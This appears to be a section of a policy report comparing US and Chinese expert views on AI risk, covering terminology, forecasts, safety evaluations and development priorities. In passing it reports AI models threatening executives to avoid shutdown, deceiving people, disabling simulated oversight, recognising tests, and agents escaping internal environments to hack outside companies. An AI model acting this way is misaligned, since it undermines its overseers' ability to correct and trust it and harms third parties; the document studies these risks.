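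Analysts disagree about whether Chinese policy documents refer to AGI. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 calls for "exploring pathways" towards 通用人工智能, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates as AGI while cautioning that the Chinese term may not have the same connotations. A few months later, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University wrote in the report by Xiao and colleagues that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes nearly the opposite view to Lu's.

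Lu can be right if the plan means general-purpose AI, and Jamestown if it means machines that match people at most intellectual work. An American who assumes the second meaning may conclude that China is racing to build such machines, when the plan may call only for a model that can help in a factory, a school and a hospital. The phrase "exploring pathways" also gives no date. The safest translation is probably "general AI", with a note, unless the original writer adds "AGI" or describes human-level abilities.

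### The same problem in English

English speakers also disagree about these terms. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) said that British and American moves to treat safety mainly as a security issue could be risky, depending on how leaders define safety. A narrow definition might leave out biased decisions by AI, for example. Four American senators wrote in 2024 that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI means or when a system would qualify.

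The meaning of "existential risk" varies even more. Don Beyer, an American congressman, explained it as "the end of humanity". Brookings' experts set a much lower threshold, including any event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, about 1.6 billion people, or makes half of global infrastructure or the livable environment immediately unusable. Their definition doesn't require the infrastructure to stay unusable, so a software failure that shut down half of it for a day would arguably count.

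They define catastrophic risk with the same percentages for a single nation. Under this definition, permanent harm to 2,000 people in a country of 10,000 would be a catastrophe, but an attack that killed 60 million of about 340 million Americans and did no other lasting harm would not. An expert who used these definitions could give a much higher probability for existential risk than one who meant extinction, and a lower one for some disasters that most people would call catastrophic.

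Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that policymakers also lack a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", although the term appears in a California law, a bill in the US Senate and the European code for AI developers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, so two Americans who give different probabilities may be thinking of different kinds.

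### Two definitions of loss of control compared

The Tsinghua and Brookings glossaries both define loss of control. Li writes that control is lost when an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The American experts describe it as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system".

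| | Chinese entry | American entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The system doesn't follow human objectives, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene | People can't direct or oversee the system |
| Causes | Mismatched objectives, failures in managing resources, drift as the system evolves | Misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication |
| Remedies | Regular testing, guardrails on inputs and outputs, early warning, emergency response | None in this entry; under "governability", the ability to detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system |

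The causes are more alike than they appear in the table, because Li also quotes TC260's description of AI that copies itself and competes with people for control.

If a hospital chatbot recommends the wrong dose and staff switch it off, the incident meets the Chinese definition but not the American one. If terrorists use a model that follows their instructions to learn how to make a nerve agent, the case falls under the weapons-knowledge part of the Chinese entry, but the Americans would need another term for it. If a system deceives its operators, copies itself abroad and keeps running because nobody can stop it, both definitions clearly apply.

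Both groups count an AI system that people can't oversee or stop as a loss of control, and both want people to be able to intervene. But their agreement is limited. Neither definition requires the loss of control to be permanent or to cause serious harm, and neither indicates how likely it is. The Chinese remedies also include guardrails that keep a model's output "compliant", which in China can mean politically acceptable.

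### The work of the two glossary teams

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held a Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, completing 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams write parallel glossaries instead of a shared one. Each side explains what it means by a term, which avoids compromise definitions that hide differences.

Progress has been slow. Brookings published its first glossary in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings then added only one more term, on 20 January 2026, the day Tsinghua CISS published its entry on loss of control.

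Some terms were hard to translate because the American and Chinese armed forces organise command differently. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent of "chain of command" and used "command relationship" as the closest term. For Americans, a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest Chinese concept covers the whole process of receiving orders, judging the situation and deciding what to do.

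The Chinese experts described "meaningful human control" over weapons as a concept developed by scholars, "not an official military term." They took it to mean that people confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. The American definition also requires operators to have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful. Approving a strike after seeing only a green light on a screen would arguably meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

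Chinese and American definitions of autonomous weapons differ in a similar way. China considers such weapons "unacceptable" if they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction. If a weapon must have all five features, one that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would not qualify, though it would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, which includes systems that operators can override. Diplomats from both countries could therefore call for a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" but disagree about which weapons it would cover.

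None of these definitions binds a government, and they do not show what most AI researchers mean, since the teams consist largely of specialists in security and military affairs. Other efforts involve only one side, such as the public glossary from ETO, a data project at CSET, which gives English translations for thousands of Chinese technology terms. The glossary can make translations more consistent, but a translation will still be wrong if the Chinese author uses a term in an unusual sense.

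### Agreement in words only

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes in the report by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Qi adds that AI can be embedded at many points in these systems, not just at "the button".

Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and an officer has eight minutes to decide whether to recommend a counterattack. Two negotiators could both sincerely endorse the leaders' sentence and still disagree about whether this is human control. One might say it is because the officer makes the decision, while the other might object that the officer has no time to check the report.

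The phrase also leaves open which humans should have control. Colville's team asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI about democratization in Taiwan, and it replied that there was no such thing. To a Chinese official, such an answer can show that the model is under control. Colville counts this kind of political control among the catastrophic risks of AI because it helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion. Translating the terms perfectly would clarify this disagreement but not reduce it.

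Some differences in wording are also deliberate. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues that the American terms "existential risks" and "frontier models" make American companies seem essential to controlling the danger, while China's phrase "global public good" supports giving more countries a say. But scientists from both countries signed the Venice statement, which has "global public good" in its title, so a term that suits one government can still be accepted by scientists from the other country.

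Differences in wording explain some of the apparent gap between American and Chinese experts, especially in disputes over whether a Chinese document is about AGI, catastrophe or censorship. But much of the disagreement about AI risk occurs within a single language. Li Hang and Zhang Hongjiang disagreed in Chinese, on the same panel, about whether machines could acquire emotions, and LeCun and Bengio disagree in English about the dangers of advanced AI. There appears to be no published study in which American and Chinese experts estimated the probability of the same fully defined event, each in their own language, and without one nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from wording.

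Diplomats can test a phrase such as "human control" before they sign it. They could describe ten incidents, such as a model that ignores a shutdown command for an hour or an officer who approves a strike without seeing the evidence, and ask each side separately which ones violate human control. If the answers differ on six of the ten, the two governments do not yet agree on what the phrase prohibits.

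## Forecasts and test results as a source of disagreement

An American and a Chinese expert who agree on what "loss of control" means may still disagree about how likely it is. Their answers depend mostly on four factual beliefs: when very capable AI will arrive, whether today's methods lead to it, whether it would act against its makers, and whether safeguards would hold if it did. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 but thinks it will be obedient has little reason to fear losing control of it. An expert who expects it in 2070 may worry far more, though less urgently, if they think it will resist correction.

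### When very capable AI will arrive

The available forecasts don't show that Chinese experts expect powerful AI later than American experts do, so they don't support the idea that longer timelines make Chinese experts less worried. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected powerful AI sooner than others did. The CAICT think tank called loss of control of AGI unlikely in the near term, but that judgement doesn't cover later decades.

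The two communities may differ more in what they talk about than in what they forecast. Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview, the host summarised Tse as saying that Chinese developers focus less than Americans on AGI dates and self-improving AI, and more on useful applications. But a researcher who seldom discusses when AGI will arrive may still expect it by 2035.

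Government plans are no clearer about when officials expect AGI. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the question as an argument between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points to AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong. The sceptic replies that some projects planned data centres with only 1,024 AI training chips, and that the industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse. The Jamestown Foundation sides with the believer and considers AGI a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. Neither side's evidence includes a date, and a small data centre might mean that officials expect AGI late, or only that they could not get more chips.

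### Whether language models lead to general intelligence

Many of China's best-known scientists have doubted that large language models can reach general intelligence by themselves. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected their reasons in January 2025:

- The physical world. Zhang Ya-Qin said that the models cannot "truly understand the physical world". Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu AI, argued that human-level AI has to be "embodied in the world", as a robot is.
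- Reasoning. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, complained of weak logic and of models that do not know when or why they are wrong. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, added that they cannot reason about causes.
- Memory. Zheng also mentioned catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.
- Cost. Both Zheng and Zhang thought the models used computing power inefficiently.

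Zhu was the bluntest, comparing the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon.

It is hard to tell how common this view was. Hannas and colleagues were looking for criticism, and concluded only that "an influential part" of China's AI community shared it. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) calls such scepticism the "prevailing consensus", but bases this on a survey published in March 2023, before China had released its first AI chatbot. Fu concedes that some experts may have changed their minds since.

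Several of the critics also had an alternative to promote. Zhu's institute exists to pursue a different route to general AI, Zeng Yi is building a system modelled on the brain, and Huang Tiejun's academy has invested heavily in brain emulation. Tang's doubts are more persuasive because he has designed several language models, though he also thought making them larger "still has a long way to go".

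American researchers had much the same doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) published a study of the field that included a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the study's reasons included poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and gaps in causal reasoning. Zheng and Zhu had made nearly the same complaints.

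The AAAI figure covers all regions together, but one can work out a minimum for North America, where 53% of the sample was based. Suppose that everyone in the other 47% was sceptical. North Americans must then have supplied the remaining 29 points of the 76, and

29 / 53 ≈ 0.55

so at least 55% of them were sceptical too. This assumes that the people who answered the question had the same regional mix as the whole sample. Respondents could choose their topics, and only slightly more than half answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Even so, the survey gives no reason to regard scepticism about language models as especially Chinese.

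Some of these doubts are now outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. By late 2026, such systems were working on research mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that they cannot reason through a hard problem or plan a long piece of work is no longer credible. Fu quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, as saying in April 2025 that large models were still far from being production tools, but this is no longer true, at least for programmers.

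Other objections have held up better. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that leading systems struggled to reason about physical space, and training the largest models remains expensive. Caixin's May commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) claimed that the "brute-force era" of AI was hitting a wall and recommended the approach of Zhu's institute, which aims to give machines values and motivations of their own. Developments since then have not supported the claim. The recommended approach could also make control harder, since a machine with its own motivations is safe only if those motivations are the right ones.

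The AAAI prediction may never be settled, because it concerned scaling alone. Recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. If these techniques turn a language model into AGI, the two sides could still disagree about whether the sceptics were right that scaling was not enough, but the answer would not change how dangerous the system was.

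Nor does doubting language models mean doubting the danger. Zhang, Tang, Huang and Zeng have all signed at least one of the joint warnings about severe risks. Most of these critics expect general AI to come from another method, or from language models combined with one. Take an expert who gives language models a 60% chance of leading to AGI by 2050 and thinks nothing else will work. A second expert gives them only 20%, but thinks that if they fail, another method has a 50% chance. The second expert's total is

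0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

or 60%, the same as the first's. The two disagree about which laboratory to watch, and perhaps about which safety tests to write, but not about how likely AGI is.

### The argument from the capability gap

Xiaomeng Lu explains Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech by saying that Chinese officials paid more attention to model safety as Chinese models caught up. This explanation is partly about what the officials believed. Lu adds in DigiChina's forum that they had thought regulating applications was enough, and that extinction had seemed less imminent to them than to some Western researchers.

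The change may have happened because officials came to believe that the danger was closer, or only because they wanted influence abroad. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

One weakness of the first version is that being behind never protected China, since a system that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco could attack computers in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. The lag gave officials less reason to restrict their own developers, so it explains China's light rules on the models themselves better than it explains a low estimate of the risk.

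Timing also doesn't establish why officials talked more about loss of control. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese models caught up, the best models anywhere became much more capable, and China's AI diplomacy grew more ambitious. Any of these could explain the change. Xi's speech coincided with both the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Earlier warnings are more informative. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, an expert with access to the leadership, was already warning about self-improving AI a year before Xi's speech.

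Only actions that would be pointless as diplomacy can distinguish a change of belief from a change of diplomatic tactics. For example, regulators might hold back a popular Chinese model because it resisted shutdown in a test. Ministries might fund research on controlling AI without advertising it abroad. Testing might continue after talks with the United States broke down, or after Chinese models fell behind again.

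A rough calculation shows why such actions count for more than speeches. Suppose that a worried leader has an 80% chance of giving a speech about loss of control, and that a leader who only wants influence has a 70% chance. If both types were equally likely beforehand, hearing the speech raises the probability that the leader is worried only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

or 53%. Now suppose that the worried leader has a 40% chance of blocking a domestic model and the other has a 5% chance. Seeing a model blocked raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. The inputs are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar contrast.

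The evidence so far is mixed. Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association, unlike the British and American institutes, did not seem designed to test advanced models, which suggests that its purpose was partly diplomatic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. This is weaker evidence of what people at those companies believe than it sounds, because compliance was patchy everywhere. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached red lines, but few people would conclude from this that everyone at those companies thinks AI is safe.

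On the other side, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested models for the dangers that Xi mentioned. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance. Such steps require some sacrifice from companies, but they reveal more about the companies than about officials. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish. If those rules cover resistance to shutdown as well as political content, Lu's first version will look much stronger.

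### What Chinese groups have measured

Experiments can provide evidence on whether AI systems act against their makers and whether safeguards hold, though they can't show when AGI will arrive. For example, Fu reports that in June 2025 Andrew Yao illustrated the existential risk of language models with a test in which a model sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

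The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in July 2025, along with test results for more than 20 models. The tests covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four directly concern loss of control, which official Chinese testing at the time largely neglected. The researchers applied the yellow and red lines of the AI-45° Law to each area, and held that a model above a red line should not be developed or deployed further. All the models fell either in the green zone (below the yellow line) or in the yellow zone (between the two lines). In February 2026 the laboratory issued version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*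 (2026), saying that rapid progress made frequent re-evaluation necessary.

The colours depend on where the researchers drew the lines. A model that self-replicates in 25% of attempts is green if the yellow line is 30%, but would be yellow if the line were 20%. The finding that no model was red covers models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that compares models over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest risk index recorded for any model rose within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

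A risk index can rise even when models behave no worse. Concordia AI, which scores models for both capability and safety, found that models designed to reason step by step were far more capable than others but about equally safe. As a simplified example, let risk equal capability multiplied by the share of safety tests that a model fails. If capability rises from 40 to 60 points and the model still fails 20% of the tests, the index rises by 50%, from 8 to 12. The published figures also track the riskiest model so far, so they can never fall, and one careless developer can raise them even while all the others improve.

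For loss of control, Concordia AI relied partly on MASK, a test of whether models are honest. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50. Honesty is worth measuring because a dishonest model could mislead its developers about its abilities or plans, but it is only a proxy for the risk of losing control. A chatbot that flatters its users would score badly even if it had no ability to escape, and a model that openly said it would refuse to shut down might score well.

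Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that the trends had diverged by the first quarter of that year, with safeguards against misuse improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. One possible reason is that refusals are easier to train and check. A developer can give a model a thousand requests for help with nerve agents and count how often it refuses, but has no comparable way to measure what the model would do if it had a chance to avoid correction.

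In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the increase.

### How the results compare with Western tests

Chinese and Western evaluators who have examined similar abilities have mostly reached similar conclusions. Concordia AI found four models that beat human experts at finding faults in biological laboratory procedures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also concludes that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. Both organizations also saw rapid gains in models' cyberattack skills.

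UK AISI tested five leading models on self-replication in the third quarter of 2025. They were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. These results fit the Shanghai finding that no model had crossed a red line. UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in practice or would try to do so unprompted.

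Western reviewers have also criticised precautions against loss of control, the area where Concordia AI saw safety stagnate. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, companies scored worst on existential safety. None got above a C-, and most got a D or lower. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, largely on their published policies and research. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so a low grade for any of them may partly reflect the missing answers. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI used a quite different method, running tests on the models themselves, so the two results support each other.

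The Chinese results show no sign of national favouritism. Concordia AI rated OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as the most consistently low-risk. Loss-of-control risk rose most sharply in Grok, from the American company xAI, and biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan.

But the two sets of results are not fully independent. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, helped develop MASK, and Tse advised OpenAI on the release of early language models before founding Concordia AI. The agreement shows that specialists who use similar tests get similar results. It is weaker evidence about the views of Chinese engineers who have never run such a test or doubt that it measures anything important.

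Evaluators' access to AI companies also differs between the two countries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that companies use internally, which tests of released products can't reveal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did. CAICT assesses Chinese companies' models, but the companies register for it themselves, according to ChinAI. It is therefore hard for outsiders to know whether Chinese developers have had similar trouble with their internal agents.

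### What experts from both countries accept

The review by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a shared statement of the facts. Its senior advisers included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and the Princeton sceptic Arvind Narayanan. Its writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor. China, but not the United States, is listed among the countries that nominated members of the expert panel, though many researchers at American institutions took part.

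Contributing is a weaker commitment than signing. The panel gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer explains that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the industry reviewers, but no Chinese developer was. What one can say is that experts from both countries had a chance to object to the following account:

| Question | What the review treats as established | What it leaves open |
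|---|---|---|
| When will very capable AI arrive? | The length of tasks AI agents can do has doubled about every seven months since 2019 | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or speed up |
| Do current methods lead there? | More computing power and better training after the initial stage still improve models | Whether shortages of data or energy will halt the gains |
| Would AI act against its makers? | Models have deceived people and disabled simulated oversight in laboratories | Whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control |
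| Would safeguards hold? | Models often recognise tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed | Whether current research on alignment will be enough |

Experts in both countries can accept every laboratory result in the second column and still give very different probabilities, because the open questions concern future systems. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control as they scale up. They also find it hard to say when a model would be dangerous enough to justify compulsory precautions.

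Experts argue less about misuse than about loss of control, because everyone accepts that terrorists and criminals exist and want weapons. In a March 2026 report, written after talks with Brookings in Munich, Tsinghua CISS warned that terrorists and criminal gangs with advanced AI could seriously threaten international security. Judging the risk of loss of control requires a forecast of how machines will behave, and no one has yet been able to check such a forecast.

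Some of the review's judgements are already becoming outdated. In February 2026, its assessment was that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that there was no immediate risk of losing control. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, five months later, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. People can regain control after such an incident, so it does not meet the review's definition of loss of control, but it makes it harder to argue that the only evidence of models evading restrictions comes from laboratory simulations.

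Different beliefs about the facts clearly explain much of the disagreement among individuals. They explain less of the apparent gap between the countries, because both countries have experts on each side. Russell and Narayanan, who advised on the same review, disagree more about the danger of advanced AI than Russell and Yao do.

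## Development priorities as a source of disagreement

Experts in the two countries may also see similar dangers but give them different priority. No one appears to have published a survey in which experts from both countries choose between, for example, a safer model next year and a more capable one now. One therefore has to infer their priorities from their arguments and from what their institutions do when safety and progress conflict.

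### The formula of development and security

Chinese policy documents often pair development (发展) with security (安全, *anquan*). China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving the two equal emphasis. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) interprets this wording as a shift towards innovation, because an earlier draft was more restrictive and the leadership wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The AI-45° Law applies a similar idea to engineering by holding that developers should improve safety as fast as capability.

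The formula gives officials no rule for cases where the two goals conflict. If a test for dangerous behaviour would delay a model by three months, one official could require it for security and another could waive it for development, both citing the same regulation. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the researcher Kristy Loke writes that China's cabinet wanted regulators to resolve such conflicts by issuing prompt but narrow bans and by not discouraging innovation by companies acting in good faith.

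The two goals also overlap. *Anquan* includes national security, so a country that depends on a rival's chips has an *anquan* problem even if all its AI models always follow instructions. On this view, failing to develop AI is a danger. Loke traces China's concern with self-reliance partly to American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Within weeks, Xi Jinping told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

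Chinese experts often express the same concern as a right to develop. Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy, wrote of the 2024 government talks that most Chinese experts were "more concerned about China's right to development in the AI field", including the limits imposed by American export controls. It expected American companies to care more about preventing existential risk. This is an observer's judgement, not a survey result. Some of the Chinese experts also believed that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did. Their focus on development may therefore have rested partly on a belief that China had done its share on safety.

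Cai Cuihong, who helps lead an AI governance centre at Fudan University, argued in May 2026 that only a few AI problems should be treated as security issues. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai as writing that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", or for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange. But Cai also listed loss of control over autonomous systems among the dangers that China and the United States should tackle together.

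The argument that backwardness is dangerous justifies developing some AI, but not every kind at any speed. A country can improve its rural clinics with software that reads X-rays without building a system that designs its own successor. The argument is harder to dismiss for cyberdefence, because an older model may not stop an attack that uses a newer one.

### The Asia Society's conversations in Shanghai

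Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people at Chinese laboratories and to contacts close to the regulators during the July 2026 conference. He found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a separate research priority, and that they already find the rules burdensome. Regulators concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction".

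Graylin does not say how many people he consulted. He mentions "several" or "multiple" people and names none of them in his discussion of safety. His colleague Ran Guo reports consulting five people, but they worked in health care. Graylin's findings are useful because people may be franker in private than in a speech, but readers cannot tell whether the findings reflect three or thirty conversations about safety.

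Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. If the United States really cared about safety, they argued, it would let Chinese companies have more computing power. Those companies also want the chips for commercial reasons, and a shortage does not force them to cut testing. Suppose a laboratory uses two of its 100 units of computing power for safety tests, and restrictions reduce its total to 50. If testing keeps its 2% share, it gets one unit and leaves 49 for everything else. If the laboratory instead keeps both units of testing, it has 48 left for other work, only about 2% less.

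Staff time may be a more serious constraint. Graylin reports that engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, and some of them might otherwise have worked on safety. The argument could be checked by offering Chinese laboratories extra computing power that they could use only for safety tests. If they showed little interest, a lack of chips would probably not be the main reason for their limited testing.

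Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more optimistic. He believed Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal in a year, and he heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development, while Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks.

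Triolo and Graylin could both be right, since their accounts may reflect different priorities within China. Triolo wrote mostly about institutions that specialise in safety, whereas Graylin's findings concern commercial laboratories and regulators. Graylin also noticed that loss of control was getting more attention in some safety institutions.

Officials' career incentives can also put development ahead of reducing catastrophic risk, without any expert having chosen that order. According to Graylin, China's regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An official who privately feared an AI catastrophe would earn little credit for making one less likely. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that six provincial-level governments had issued policies on AGI or large models, which mainly promoted development but also covered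 safety testing.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association shows how experts who worry about catastrophe have worked within the official formula. It debuted publicly in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, credit its creation to a group of well-connected experts including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng. These experts did not put development first. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and much more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

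The group wanted a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in late 2023. During 2024, several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. The founders settled on a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one.

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. A simpler explanation is that each name follows local habit, since the Chinese formula normally puts development first and the foreign institutes were called "AI safety institutes".

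The membership also reflects both aims. One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to represent the development side or just to provide administrative support.

The founders still managed to include strong language about catastrophe at the launch. The English version of their document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version names the same risks but calls only for early warning (预警), without thresholds. It therefore leaves open how dangerous a system must be before someone has to react, which a threshold would specify.

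Singer and colleagues consider the association's founding a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risk, but say they are a minority in Chinese AI policy. They think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. In June 2025, they saw signs that the association might be influencing China's leaders, who had recently warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, but they could not yet tell whether it would be able to change domestic policy.

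They proposed the World AI Conference that July as an early test, but the government's action plan there left out loss of control. Xi's mention of loss of control a year later could have had several other causes.

This case supports the idea that the government put development first. It also suggests that the founders accepted the official pairing because it gave them a hearing. Anyone who judged the founders' priorities by the association's Chinese name would underestimate their concern.

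### Competition and money in the United States

American leaders also give development high priority. Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

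The argument that slowing down would hand China the lead closely resembles the Chinese argument that failing to develop is dangerous. Both treat falling behind as a risk to national security, so people can accept either one while being very worried about AI. Suppose that each country that races adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a worldwide AI catastrophe, and each that goes slowly adds only 1. A country that falls behind suffers a further harm that it considers as bad as 6 points of risk, and the country that gets ahead gains as much. The total harm to the United States is then:

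| | China races | China goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| United States races | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 1 − 6 = 0 |
| United States goes slowly | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In this invented example, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and suffer a harm of 10, although it would have been 2 if both had slowed down. Experts in the two countries have identical beliefs and priorities, yet each group would oppose slowing down alone.

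A better question is whether an expert would support a slowdown that both countries could verify, because people who only fear falling behind should say yes and those who put development first should still say no. Sam Altman of OpenAI seems closer to the first group. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports his argument that the two countries should not risk losing control of AI in a race to dominate it. He thought a deal could fit in "a one-page document". Trump's reply doesn't show what he would do if China slowed down too.

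Anthropic has argued both for an American lead and for caution. In May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, the company published a report on AI leadership. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the report warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American models. That September, Dario Amodei called for slower development. The two positions are consistent if a lead gives companies time for safety work. A company could spend six months on tests and stay in front if it were 12 months ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. However, Anthropic also benefits commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up before the tests are finished.

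Commercial pressure is probably stronger in the United States. The Fudan analysis cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI is about 23 times as high there as in China. Investors expect a return on that money, and a company that holds back a model for safety reasons delays that return.

Comparing AI companies' warnings with their spending would be a good test of their priorities, but they rarely publish comparable figures. Spending labeled "safety" can also include work that protects sales but does little to prevent extinction, such as teaching a chatbot not to insult customers.

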